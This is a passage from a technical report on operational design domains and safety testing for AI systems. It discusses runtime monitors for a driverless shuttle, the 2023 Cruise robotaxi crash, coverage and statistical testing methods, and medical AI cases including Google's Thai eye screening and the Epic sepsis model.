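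An input can resemble the training data and still fall outside the ODD. Only about 64 per cent of the 12,212 images in the original training set lay inside the approach path that the ODD allows. Dario and colleagues removed the rest before training. Otherwise, the second monitor would have learned to treat forbidden approaches as normal. Similarly, an out-of-distribution monitor might accept the manager's evening run if the shuttle's training pictures included night scenes.

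Neither monitor would have helped the kneeling contractor. The light, rain and speed were all within limits, and the image had ordinary brightness and edges. A monitor that interprets the content of a scene might detect an unusual posture, but it is much harder to build.

Dario and colleagues therefore add a third type of monitor, which looks for signs that the model itself is failing. Their monitor records the ranges of the model's internal values during correct detections and raises an alarm when new values fall outside them. This comes closest to checking whether a condition is in S, though only for the model, not the whole vehicle.

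Extra monitors also cause more false alarms. If each of the four image properties excludes a different 1 per cent of ordinary images, the monitor rejects 4 per cent. At ten images a second, that is a false alarm every two and a half seconds. The shuttle could not stop for each of them, so it would have to wait for several in a row, which uses up the time budget.

### Vision-language models as sensors

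There are dedicated sensors for light and rain, but not for worn lane markings or temporary barriers. *Operating Within the Operational Design Domain* (Ünal, Dierend and colleagues, 2026) tested whether vision-language models, which answer questions about images, could recognise such conditions without special training. If so, engineers could extend an ODD monitor by writing a new description instead of training a new detector.

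The researchers collected 2,320 photographs, ten for each of 232 conditions. The conditions ranged from road markings and signs to hail, but excluded people and vehicles, which existing detectors handle well. The researchers first compared nine ways of prompting OpenAI's GPT-4o. Given a plain list of all the conditions, the model identified the right one in 40 per cent of the photographs. The best method raised this to 73 per cent by dividing the list among five prompts, such as one for weather and one for signs, and telling the model how to reason through each.

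Asking the model to review its own answers lowered the result to 36 per cent. Asking it to start by identifying the type of road lowered the result to 22 per cent, apparently because an early mistake ruled out the right answer later.

With the best method, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 73 per cent, GPT-4o 72 in a second run, Meta's Llama 4 Maverick 67 and the smaller Molmo 45. Maverick did best on weather, with 77 per cent, but that category has only 12 conditions, so its lead over GPT-4o is about six pictures.

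Each photograph had only one label, so this test could not measure false alarms. A second test measured them on street images with fewer, more common categories. All four models found more than 90 per cent of the labelled objects, but between 18 and 54 per cent of their reports were wrong. Ünal and colleagues note that a false alarm can trigger a needless stop, which is dangerous in dense traffic.

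The researchers conclude that 73 per cent is too low for a car to rely on such a model alone, but good enough to help people check a route before a service starts. All four models date from 2024 or 2025, and newer ones would probably do better, but the researchers chose pictures that showed each condition clearly, mostly by day. Repeated looks add limited protection because three frames of the same worn marking are far from independent. If they were independent, a model that misses 27 per cent of conditions would miss only 2 per cent after three looks. The best method also queries the model five times per image, and in a moving vehicle those queries would have to fit within the sensing delay.

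### Remote operators

A company can also have a person in a control room help when the vehicle cannot continue. In remote assistance, the person gives advice and the vehicle still drives itself. In remote driving, the person steers and brakes over a mobile network. *Remote Assistance or Remote Driving* (2025) warns that because remote driving depends on the network, its ODD can split into "ODD-Islands", separate areas where the connection is good enough.

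Mapping those patches is useful, but Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026) argue in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* that the ODD should not be based on the connection. Nobody can guarantee the connection, because the vehicle's maker controls neither the masts nor the number of people using them.

In one example, a driverless car reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain (ODD), and a remote operator guides it in. Halfway through, the connection fails and the operator can no longer stop the car. The automated driving system can't be relied on as a backup because its designers never meant it to handle roadworks, which is why the operator was needed. Nobody has defined what the car should do next.

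Braking in a straight line is not a reliable fallback. In earlier work on urban roads, some of the same researchers simulated a human-driven car following a remotely driven car that lost its connection, and found a high probability of a rear-end collision.

They propose instead that remote operation should have its own ODD, containing only conditions in which the vehicle can complete a minimal risk manoeuvre without a connection. A separate onboard system could perform the manoeuvre. For example, if a vehicle can drive itself on a motorway in dry weather and its emergency system can also bring it to a safe stop in rain, a remote operator may drive it in rain but not in snow.

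The shuttle's makers could apply the same rule to roadworks. If the shuttle treats the connection as lost after one second without a signal, it travels 7 metres in that second at 25 km/h, but 1.4 metres at 5 km/h. Remote operation past a contractor at walking pace might be acceptable if a laser scanner stops the shuttle for any obstacle. If the shuttle has only the original detector, roadworks should stay outside the remote ODD as well.

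Brettin and colleagues acknowledge that their emergency system would amount to Level 4 automation, since no person on board could take over from it. This weakens the case for remote driving as a way to avoid the difficulties of Level 4. The system's task is still smaller, because it only has to stop the vehicle safely, not complete the trip. Germany's 2025 regulation on remotely driven vehicles requires a function for minimal risk manoeuvres but does not specify in detail how it should work.

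### The Cruise crash

On the evening of 2 October 2023, an empty Cruise robotaxi in San Francisco carried out a fallback that made an accident worse. A pedestrian had crossed in front of it against a "Do Not Walk" signal and paused in the next lane. A human-driven Nissan hit the pedestrian there without braking and threw them into the robotaxi's path. The Nissan's driver fled. The engineering firm Exponent, which Cruise hired to find the causes, reconstructed the sequence:

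| Time from the robotaxi's impact | Event |
|---|---|
| 2.9 s before | The Nissan hits the pedestrian at 21.7 mph |
| 0.78 s before | The pedestrian lands in the robotaxi's lane |
| 0.25 s before | The robotaxi begins to brake and steer |
| 0 s | The robotaxi hits the pedestrian at 18.6 mph, then runs over them |
| 1.78 s after | The robotaxi stops |
| 1.83 s after | It moves off again with the pedestrian underneath |
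| 8.8 s after | It stops for good |

In the second movement, the robotaxi dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet (6 metres) at up to 7.7 mph. The pedestrian survived with severe injuries.

Cruise had designed its cars to either stay in place or pull over out of traffic after a collision, depending on what they had hit, where the impact was and how severe it seemed. Just before this impact, the laser sensors that tracked objects for the collision software could detect only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software used an inaccurate position for the pedestrian, classed the frontal collision as a side impact and directed the car to pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane, where it was supposed to end up, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

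Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. The pedestrian's legs were visible to a side camera throughout, but the software never identified them. The car stopped because of a check meant for malfunctions. The pedestrian's body resisted the car's movement, so one wheel turned differently from the others, and the car treated the mismatch as a degraded state.

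The Nissan's driver caused the first collision, and without it the second would not have happened. It is less clear whether the robotaxi could still have avoided the pedestrian. Exponent concluded that it might not have been able to, even by reacting to the Nissan's collision, but this is hard to reconcile with Exponent's own timings. Braking could have been commanded as late as 0.78 seconds before impact, and the Nissan struck the pedestrian 2.1 seconds before that point. Software that treated a collision in the next lane as a reason to brake would therefore have had about two seconds to respond. A human driver would probably have been too slow, because people typically take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night.

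Koopman (2024), in *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap*, adds that the robotaxi sped up while the pedestrian was still crossing in front of it, although California's road rules seem to require drivers to slow down. Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* (2023) describes the car as having "braked aggressively", but it slowed by only half a mile per hour before impact.

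Neither the Nissan's driver nor the pedestrian's decision to cross explains why the robotaxi then dragged the pedestrian. Exponent thought that an alert human driver would have known they had hit something and would not have driven on without checking, but the robotaxi moved off after a twentieth of a second.

The underlying design flaw was that a single uncertain judgement about the point of impact was enough to let the car move. Let p be the probability that someone is under or against the car, H the harm of moving in that case, and B the harm of blocking the lane for a few minutes. Moving is justified only if

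pH < B

If dragging a person is 10,000 times as bad as blocking the lane, the car should stay put unless the probability that moving would drag someone is below one in 10,000. The probability was much higher than that, because the car had just hit something its software was programmed to treat as a possible pedestrian.

B is not always small, as the delayed fire engines show. Koopman thinks Cruise may have programmed the immediate pull-over in response to criticism of such blockages, in which case it reduced one hazard by creating a worse one. The published investigation does not confirm this explanation.

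Cruise recalled the collision software in all 950 of its driverless systems in November 2023 and told NHTSA that an updated car would have remained stationary in the same situation. The recall documents do not explain how the new software decides. Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) estimated that the old version could lead to another collision with a risk of serious injury every 10 million to 100 million miles. Over the 271 million driverless miles that Waymo had reached by June 2026, that rate would mean between 3 and 27 such collisions.

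Koopman would have a car that has hit a pedestrian stay still until a person confirms that it can move. The robotaxi asked its remote assistance centre for help but moved off without waiting for an answer. The centre received a video of the impact within seconds, but by then the dragging was well under way. Requiring the car to wait would also work if the connection failed, because the car would stay where it was.

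## From the stated scope to training data, targets and tests

Developers rely on tests to catch design mistakes, but they usually plan the tests from the same written ODD as the training data. A condition missing from the ODD will therefore probably be missing from both the training data and the tests.

### How an omission reaches the test set

The shuttle's ODD still has no row for the position of the sun, whose glare hides pedestrians on clear December mornings. Nobody has to be careless at any later stage for this gap to survive:

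| Stage | What the makers do | What happens to low sun |
|---|---|---|
| Recording | Film the route on 30 days, chosen to cover every row of the ODD | The cold days happen to be overcast, except for one morning |
| Labelling | Ask annotators to draw a box round each person and discard frames that are too washed out | The annotators discard 400 frames, nearly all from that morning |
| Target | Require the detector to find 99 per cent of the labelled people | A person without a label cannot count as a miss |
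| Testing | Set aside a random fifth of the labelled frames | No test frame shows low sun |

Suppose the detector finds 99.3 per cent of the people in the test frames. That is a fair estimate of how well it works on frames that annotators could label. Testing it on ten times as many such frames would make the estimate more precise, but would still not show how well the detector works in glare.

The labelling stage did the most damage because it discarded the evidence the makers had of the problem. If the annotators had recorded where and when each discarded frame was taken, somebody might have asked why so many came from the same road before nine in the morning.

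Engineers try to prevent such gaps through traceability, which means linking each row of the ODD to the recordings, labelling rules, targets and test results that depend on it. The links might show the shuttle's makers that they have no test frames of rain on the steepest slope, but they can't show that the ODD omits low sun, because low sun has no row to link from. To find that omission, the makers have to search the recordings for frames that the ODD does not describe.

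*What Did I Learn?* (2025), a paper on AI trajectory planners, describes two coverage measures from earlier work by de Gelder and colleagues that suit these two searches. Type I coverage is the share of the ODD that the recorded scenarios cover. Type II coverage is the share of the recorded driving that fits the team's catalogue of scenario categories. The shuttle's makers could reach 100 per cent Type I coverage without any frames of low sun. Their catalogue had no category for glare, so the 400 washed-out frames would have lowered their Type II coverage if the annotators had marked them as glare instead of throwing them away.

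### What an average leaves out

Suppose the makers notice the glare and add it to the ODD. They collect new test frames showing 10,000 people, only 50 of them in glare. The detector finds 60 per cent of the people in glare and 99.2 per cent of the rest. As with the kneeling people, the rare failures barely lower the overall score, which at 99.0 per cent still meets the target.

A separate score for low sun would reveal the failure, because a detector that misses one person in a hundred will almost never miss 20 out of 50. Showing that a repair has worked takes more pictures. If a detector misses nobody in n independent tests, its makers can be 95 per cent confident that its miss rate is below about 3/n. That limit is 6 per cent after 50 tests, and lowering it to 1 per cent takes about 300.

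The mix of test cases can also change a system's measured accuracy, even when the system stays the same. *Probabilistic Modelling of Operational Design Domains* (Wiesbrock, 2026) describes a hypothetical classifier that recognises 95 per cent of cats and 85 per cent of dogs. Its accuracy is 94 per cent in a test with 900 cats and 100 dogs, but 86 per cent with 100 cats and 900 dogs. At the ratio of dogs to cats in Germany, about three to four, it is 90.7 per cent. If the contract required 90 per cent, the system would fail the second test despite meeting the requirement at the German ratio.

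But a representative average can still be unfair to a group. In another of Wiesbrock's examples, a railway requires its detector to miss at most one person in 100 million. The detector misses one light-skinned person in 10 billion and one dark-skinned person in 50 million. If the two groups are equally common, the average is almost exactly one in 100 million, so the detector roughly meets the requirement even though it is 200 times as likely to miss a dark-skinned person as a light-skinned one. Wiesbrock proposes applying the limit to each group separately.

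That remedy is right, but it is expensive at such low rates. Wiesbrock gives a standard formula for the number of tests:

n ≥ (z₁₋α√(p(1 − p)) + z₁₋β√(p₀(1 − p₀)))² / (p − p₀)²

Here p₀ is the highest acceptable failure rate and p is the rate the developers expect, which Wiesbrock sets at half of p₀. The z values depend on the accepted risks of rejecting a good system (α) and accepting a bad one (β), and are both 1.645 if each risk is 5 per cent. A limit of 1 per cent then requires about 3,130 tests, and a limit of one in 100 million requires about 3.2 billion, for each group. Photographing that many people on railway lines is not feasible, so the evidence for the stricter limit has to come largely from simulation or from other protections around the detector.

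### Counting the combinations

Reporting each condition separately is not enough if a hazard arises from a combination of conditions. Ten attributes with five values each give 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. Photographing each combination once, at one picture every ten seconds, day and night, would take about three years.

Continuous attributes such as speed or rainfall make this worse because they have no natural list of values, so somebody has to divide them into ranges, called bins. With ten bins for each attribute instead of five, the total rises to 10 billion. But with wide bins, one test stands for cases that differ too much. If the shuttle's makers use a bin from 15 to 20 km/h, a test at 16 km/h counts for the whole bin, although on a wet, level road the shuttle needs 4.7 metres to stop from 16 km/h and 6.6 metres from 20 km/h.

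Testers often settle for covering every pair of values. Ten attributes with five values each form 45 pairs of attributes, each with 25 combinations of values, for a total of 1,125. Since a single test covers 45 of these combinations, a few dozen well-chosen tests can cover them all. Such a set could easily miss the shuttle's problem with driving downhill in rain at 20 km/h, which occurs only when all three conditions are present.

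### Covering every relevant combination

The European aviation safety agency, EASA, asks for test data that are sufficiently complete and representative of the whole ODD, but does not specify how to show completeness. *From High-Dimensional Spaces to Verifiable ODD Coverage for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems* (Stefani, Christensen and colleagues, 2026) proposes a method that removes irrelevant combinations and requires at least one example of each that remains.

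Engineers start by merging parameters that describe similar things, such as the type and intensity of precipitation, and check that merging them hides no hazards. They then work out how the remaining parameters depend on each other and remove combinations that are impossible or harmless. They divide the parameters into bins only after these steps, and can make the bins narrower where small differences matter more.

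The researchers tried the method on VerticalCAS, an experimental system that advises pilots to climb or descend to avoid another aircraft. It has five state variables: the difference in altitude, the vertical speed of each aircraft, the time until they are closest, and the previous advisory.

| Step | Combinations |
|---|---|
| Divide all five variables into bins (100 × 32 × 32 × 60 × 9) | 55,296,000 |
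| Hold the other aircraft's vertical speed and the previous advisory fixed | 192,000 |
| Remove encounters that the researchers consider harmless | 76,416 |
| Find at least one example in the existing data | 2,001 |

The last reduction relies partly on simple physics. A near mid-air collision here means passing within 100 feet vertically, and the aircraft can climb or descend at up to 3,200 feet a minute. With τ seconds left, the largest altitude difference that still matters is

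h = min(1,500, 100 + 3,200τ/60) feet

Ten seconds before the closest approach, that distance is 633 feet. The researchers can therefore ignore an aircraft 1,000 feet above, because the two cannot get close enough in time. They also remove encounters in which the aircraft are moving apart vertically.

The existing data had 1.97 million rows but covered only 2.6 per cent of the relevant combinations. This is unsurprising, since nobody had generated the data with coverage in mind, but it is a good reason not to judge a test set by its size. The method also lists the 74,415 empty combinations, which engineers can turn into new simulations.

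Most of the reduction came from holding two variables fixed, which deserves more suspicion than the physics. The scenarios kept the other aircraft in level flight, although the stated ODD lets it climb or descend, so covering all 76,416 combinations would still leave those encounters untested. Stefani and colleagues deliberately kept the study small to demonstrate the procedure. In a real project, the same shortcut would leave a large part of the ODD untested even with reported coverage of 100 per cent.

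Removing diverging encounters is also less safe than it looks. The tests are meant to find bad advisories, and a bad advisory could turn aircraft that are moving apart back towards each other.

The researchers stress that coverage is necessary but not sufficient, because one example shows that somebody tested a combination, not that the system handles the whole bin correctly. They add that conditions that look similar in the ODD may differ for the model, which is the mismatch between human and machine categories that Ryan and McDermid described.

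EASA's other demand, representativeness, can conflict with completeness. Filling every empty combination with one example gives a nearly impossible encounter the same weight as an everyday one. *Coverage-Driven Verification for Safety-by-Design in AI-Based Collision Avoidance Systems* (2026) uses a loop that checks representativeness, then completeness, and repeats when either falls short. Recording how often each combination occurs in service matters more than the order of the checks, because the team can then use a complete test set and still calculate a realistic average.

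### Weighting conditions by how often they occur

Wiesbrock starts from those frequencies and adds probabilities to an ontology, a structured list of the things that can appear in an ODD, with their attributes and possible values. Wiesbrock calls the result a probabilistically extended ontology (PEON) and develops one for driverless trains.

Engineers state how often each value occurs overall and roughly describe the dependencies between values, for instance that it does not snow in warm weather. An algorithm then looks for joint probabilities that fit both the frequencies and the dependencies. Engineers use this method because specifying a probability for every combination would be as unmanageable as the combinations themselves.

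Suppose snow falls in 5 per cent of scenes and the weather is warm in 40 per cent. If the two were independent, 2 per cent of scenes would have snow in warm weather. The rule against warm snow moves that snow into cold scenes, so it now falls in about 8 per cent of them, while the overall shares of snow and warmth stay the same. Other dependencies are looser, so the engineers can add some random variation around the rule. For example, temperature tends to rise towards midday, and high-speed lines tend to have long, gentle curves.

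The testers draw random scenes from the model, turn them into simulations and run the detector on them. They can also use the model to re-weight old test results, as with the cats and dogs, or to compare the mix of conditions in the training data with the mix expected in service. For the shuttle, that comparison would show that the training data has too few frames with low sun, provided the model included the sun's position, as Wiesbrock's weather model does.

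Wiesbrock's rule for how finely to divide the conditions is to keep dividing until the system is about equally likely to fail on any case within a class. "Pedestrian in daylight" is then too broad, because the detector fails much more often in glare. But the makers have to know about the effect of glare before they can see that the class needs dividing, and Wiesbrock admits that such systematic refinement is hardly possible in practice.

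There is little evidence for the approach so far. In earlier experiments, Wiesbrock and colleagues found that even a rough statistical model gave better estimates than combinatorial testing, and a research project used a rudimentary PEON to help test a railway object detector. The published railway model leaves out a good deal, including that drivers slow down near a level crossing. A detailed trial and a comparison with conventional methods are still to come.

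The two methods make different assumptions about which attributes matter. Stefani and colleagues take the parameters from the ODD and let experts decide which ones to merge, fix or divide finely. They treat every remaining combination as equally important, which suits encounters that are rare but could kill everyone on board. Their method needs quantities on a scale, so it cannot directly handle a category such as "standing, walking or kneeling".

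Wiesbrock's method handles categories easily. It weights conditions by frequency unless the engineers ask for a group separately, so a rare but deadly condition may get only a few tests. Neither method can supply an attribute that nobody listed. If the ODD has no row for striped cladding, a team can reach full coverage in realistic proportions without ever testing the system with a person standing in front of such cladding.

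### Intended use as a medical ODD

In medicine, the nearest thing to an ODD is a device's intended use, the general purpose its manufacturer offers it for. US regulators also look at the indications for use, which specify the disease and the patients. In 2018 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) authorised its first autonomous AI system for detecting diabetic eye disease, IDx-DR. The indications covered adults with diabetes who had not already been diagnosed with the eye disease, and they specified the camera.

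The trial behind that decision tested the system under those conditions. According to Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy*, the trial enrolled 900 primary-care patients, and the system detected the disease in 87.2 per cent of those who had it (its sensitivity) and correctly cleared 90.7 per cent of those who did not (its specificity).

An intended use is usually less detailed than the shuttle's ODD. It may specify an age group and a camera but include little about the room, the network connection or the time a nurse has for each patient. It also restricts use less. The manufacturer is not allowed to market the device for other purposes, but US doctors can generally use an authorised device outside its indications if they judge that it will help a patient.

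### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels of the retina, and it can cause blindness. Google developed a deep-learning system to detect it in photographs of the eye. An early validation analysed 25,326 images from Thailand's national screening programme, all of them gradable. Its accuracy figures therefore applied only to images good enough to grade, much as the shuttle's test score applied only to frames that annotators could label.

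Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at eleven Thai clinics that used the system. They found that the image quality the system required conflicted with what clinics with limited resources could provide. Retinal Physician reports that the system rejected between 8 and 39 per cent of images, and that poor lighting and weak connections disrupted screening.

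At those rates, the share of patients affected is larger than the share of pictures rejected. If a patient needs one good picture of each eye and rejections are independent, a rejection rate of 8 per cent leaves about 15 per cent of patients without a complete result, and a rate of 39 per cent leaves about 63 per cent without one. The actual shares would be somewhat lower, because poor conditions in a room tend to spoil both pictures.

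Rejecting a bad picture is in one way good design, because the system enforces a limit on its inputs instead of returning an unreliable grade. But the patient may then have to travel to a specialist, wait longer or give up. In the shuttle example's terms, ordinary clinic conditions were in R but outside D, and whether the rejection was a safe exit depended on what happened to the patient next. A clinic could change R by finding a more suitable room. Google could also enlarge S by training the system to grade poorer pictures, as long as they show enough of the retina.

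A larger trial makes the overall evidence more favourable. *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* followed 7,651 patients in Thailand between December 2018 and March 2020. For sight-threatening disease, the system had an accuracy of 94.7 per cent and a sensitivity of 91.4 per cent, compared with a sensitivity of 84.8 per cent for the regional specialists who checked every image as a safety measure. The clinics referred 31.5 per cent of the patients, but this figure combines disease, poor eyesight and ungradable images, so it doesn't show how many were referred only for the last reason.

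Google's own researchers found the problem because they looked for it in the field. Beede (2020), in *Healthcare AI systems that put people at the center*, presents such fieldwork as a normal part of turning research into a product. In NZ Optics' *Adding a human perspective to AI*, Beede says it should happen before a technology is widely deployed. That seems right, since a few weeks in a clinic can reveal that a room is unsuitable for taking images, which a collection of gradable images will not show.

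### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is a dangerous reaction to infection in which the body's organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise at first. Epic supplies electronic record systems to more than half of US hospitals. It also sells a model that gives each patient a sepsis risk score every 15 minutes and can alert staff. Epic developed the first version using data from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015.

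Researchers usually judge such a model by its AUC, the area under a curve that plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen patient with sepsis gets a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. Random guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect model has an AUC of 1. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83.

Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays. The AUC was 0.63. With an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, the results were:

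| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Stays with an alert | 6,971 (18 per cent) |
| Sepsis cases with an alert | 843 (33 per cent) |
| Sepsis cases without an alert | 1,709 (67 per cent) |
| Share of alerts that were correct | 12 per cent |
| Sepsis cases with an alert but no timely antibiotics | 183 (7 per cent) |

Staff would therefore have to examine about eight patients to find one with sepsis. If they looked for sepsis that would begin within four hours and re-examined the patient at every alert, the number would be 109, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*. Doctors still gave timely antibiotics to 60 per cent of the patients whom the model missed.

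Much of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the labels. Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, explains in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic identified cases from billing codes, which hospitals use inconsistently. Epic also set the start of sepsis at the time a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model thus learned to predict which cases of sepsis clinicians would recognise, and when. Wong and colleagues ignored scores from after a clinician had intervened.

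As with the shuttle's glare, the omission carried through from one design stage to the next. The model was intended for early warning, so the patients who mattered most were those nobody yet suspected of having sepsis. The labels largely left those patients out. The performance target and the internal test relied on the same labels, so the test could not expose the problem. The model's inputs also included antibiotic orders, so it could score well by following the doctors. *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (University of Michigan, 2024) describes a later Michigan study, which found that the model could not separate high-risk from low-risk patients before treatment began.

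Epic disputed the 2021 findings. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that the company said the researchers had chosen a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had skipped the tuning that hospitals need to do. It added that the model would probably have caught 183 patients whom staff might otherwise have missed. Epic also cited a study of 11,500 patients at Prisma Health in South Carolina that associated the model with 4 per cent lower mortality from sepsis.

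The objection about the threshold is weak because a higher threshold would reduce false alarms but raise the share of missed cases above 67 per cent, and the AUC does not depend on a threshold. The point about tuning is better, since adapting the model to a hospital's patients can improve the AUC. The 183 patients are a real benefit, although they account for only about one in 38 of the stays in which the model raised alerts. Singh was fairly generous to Epic and said that its analysis was not wrong but used a different definition of sepsis.

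The problem was not limited to Michigan. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* combined three studies and found an AUC of 0.65, with very large differences between hospitals. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*.

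Conditions can also change after a hospital has tested a model. Michigan Medicine's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* reports that when the first wave of COVID-19 arrived, daily sepsis alerts at 24 US hospitals rose by 43 per cent although the hospitals had 35 per cent fewer patients, or about 2.2 times as many alerts per patient. Some of the rise was appropriate because the remaining patients were sicker, but a threshold chosen in 2019 no longer produced the workload staff had planned for.

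### The revised sepsis model

Epic began work on a new version in February 2021, four months before the Michigan results appeared, according to *Epic's sepsis model less timely, study finds* in Becker's Hospital Review. The company released it in 2022. It uses a different type of model and a standard clinical definition of sepsis, Sepsis-3, and hospitals can tune it on their own records. By August 2025, Epic counted 95 organisations with 731 hospitals using the new version, while more than 100 organisations still used the old one.

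The new version is clearly better. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) followed 227,091 encounters at four US health systems, all of which had tuned the model. Its AUC was 0.82 to 0.92, against 0.65 to 0.84 for the old version on the same patients. It still produced many false alarms. At thresholds that caught 60 per cent of cases, 13 to 26 per cent of flagged patients had sepsis, and staff would have to handle 21 to 35 alerts to catch one case that began within 12 hours.

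The threshold needed to catch 60 per cent of cases ranged from a score of 14 at Michigan to 37 at Emory Healthcare in Atlanta. A hospital that copied Emory's threshold without testing it could therefore miss far more patients than it expected.

A limit on the model's scope also affects the 60 per cent. On Epic's advice, the researchers ignored scores from the first hour if the patient's blood count was not yet available, because the model is unreliable then. They excluded patients who developed sepsis in that period, who made up between 10 and 30 per cent of all sepsis cases. At Michigan, where the share was 30 per cent, catching 60 per cent of the rest means catching

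0.60 × 0.70 = 42 per cent

of all cases. Many of the excluded patients were probably ill enough on arrival for doctors to notice, so the loss may matter less than it seems. But a hospital that reads only the headline figure will not know that the limit exists.

The Sepsis-3 labels still depend on clinicians' decisions. A patient counts as a case only if somebody orders cultures and antibiotics, so a patient with untreated sepsis counts as healthy. Because alerts were live during the study, they may also have prompted some of the orders later used to identify sepsis. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version was introduced, which makes a large effect of this kind less likely.

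In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026) avoided that problem by studying the model while its alerts were hidden from staff. They tested the untuned version on 31,951 stays at three hospitals around Boston, 1,049 of them with sepsis. The AUC was 0.86 when measured once per patient and 0.62 when measured hour by hour.

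The usual once-per-patient method takes the highest score in the eight hours before sepsis for patients who develop it, and the highest score of the whole stay for everyone else. Earlier false alarms in patients who later develop sepsis are not counted. Patients without sepsis typically stayed less than five hours, so the model had little time to raise a false alarm about them. The hourly method checks each score against whether the patient develops sepsis within the next eight hours, which is closer to what a nurse needs to know. By that measure, the model gave 24 false alerts for every true one. When the researchers simulated muting each patient's alerts for eight hours after the first, a common remedy for too many alarms, the AUC fell to 0.53.

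In the four-system study, the AUC for individual predictions was much higher, at 0.75 to 0.86 for sepsis within four hours. Local tuning probably explains part of the difference. Tuttle and colleagues also compared patients only with others at the same hour of their stay. Since most sepsis began early, pooling all hours raises the AUC of a model that distinguishes new arrivals from patients who have been in hospital for days.

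Their results by age are a real example of an average that conceals a weak group. The AUC was 0.87 for patients under 34 and 0.86 for those aged 34 to 69, but 0.75 for patients over 69, who had more than half of the sepsis cases. The overall AUC was still 0.86, partly because it includes comparisons between old and young patients. Scoring an 80-year-old with sepsis above a healthy 25-year-old is easy, but it is little help on a ward where every patient is old.

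The new model ranks patients better than the old one, but neither study measured whether it saves lives. Each hospital still has to find out whether the alerts help its staff enough to justify the interruptions.

### Planned changes to a model

Replacing or retuning a model can bring old omissions back or create new ones. The FDA lets manufacturers of AI software that it regulates as a medical device seek approval for future changes in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under FDA guidance finalised in December 2024, the plan should describe each planned change, include a protocol for developing and testing it, and assess its benefits and risks. The protocol should explain how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, decide whether the new version is good enough and tell users about it. A manufacturer that follows an authorised plan does not need a new submission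 for each change.

The changes have to stay within the device's intended use. A company that sells an eye-screening system could plan to retrain it on lower-quality photographs of the same kind of patient, but could not use the plan to start detecting a different disease.

This makes the choice of test data in the plan especially important, because the manufacturer will use that data to approve each new version. If the test set contains only gradable pictures, every update can pass without anyone learning how many patients the system turns away.

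## Finding design flaws before deployment

A test set based on the written ODD cannot reveal what the ODD leaves out, so engineers also search the design for ways it could hurt someone. Makers of automated vehicles mostly use three kinds of hazard analysis, which have different starting points and find different flaws: the hazard analysis and risk assessment in ISO 26262, the SOTIF process in ISO 21448, and System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA).

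The shuttle can show how. On a Monday morning a contractor digs up the footpath outside one of the park's buildings and puts a barrier round the hole. The barrier stands clear of the lane, but people now walk round it in the road. The shuttle's map still shows an open footpath and no crossing, and the software uses the map to decide how quickly to react. At a mapped crossing it reacts to a person in half a second, which is the figure the makers used for their stopping distances. Everywhere else it takes 1.5 seconds to make sure, because reflections used to cause needless stops. At 25 km/h the shuttle therefore needs

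d = 6.94 × 1.5 + 6.94²/(2 × 4) = 16.4 metres

to stop for someone beside the barrier. Even in dry weather, the detector recognises people only from 15 metres. Every part works as designed, and the shuttle can still hit someone.

### Starting from malfunctions

An analyst following ISO 26262 begins with a description of the vehicle's functions and a list of situations in which people will use it. For each function, the analyst asks what would happen if it were missing, too strong, too weak or active at the wrong moment. Each malfunction is then paired with each situation, and the analyst rates the resulting event on three scales. Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, list the classes:

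- Severity runs from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening, survival uncertain).
- Exposure runs from E1 (very low probability of being in the situation) to E4 (high).
- Controllability runs from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL, which sets how rigorous the development has to be. The standard gives a lookup table, which is equivalent to adding the three ratings as long as none of them is zero. A total of 10 gives ASIL D, the strictest level, 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower is labelled QM, for "quality management", which means ordinary good practice is enough. The analyst then writes a safety goal for each event with an ASIL.

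The shuttle's makers consider a corrupted map file that sends the shuttle a metre out of its lane. They rate the severity S2, the exposure E4 because people often walk beside the road, and the controllability C3 because there is no driver. The total is 9, so the event gets ASIL C, and the makers add a program that checks every map file for damage. On Monday the file passes because it is exactly the file they uploaded. The check is useful against corrupted files, but Monday's hazard is a different one.

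The shuttle with the outdated map did not malfunction, because it followed its map as its designers intended. Techniques that look for broken parts miss such flaws. Failure modes and effects analysis (FMEA) lists the ways each part can fail and traces the consequences, and fault tree analysis (FTA) works back from an accident to the combinations of events that could cause it. *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* argues that such techniques suit hardware, which fails at random and at measurable rates. A software design error is present in every copy until somebody changes the design.

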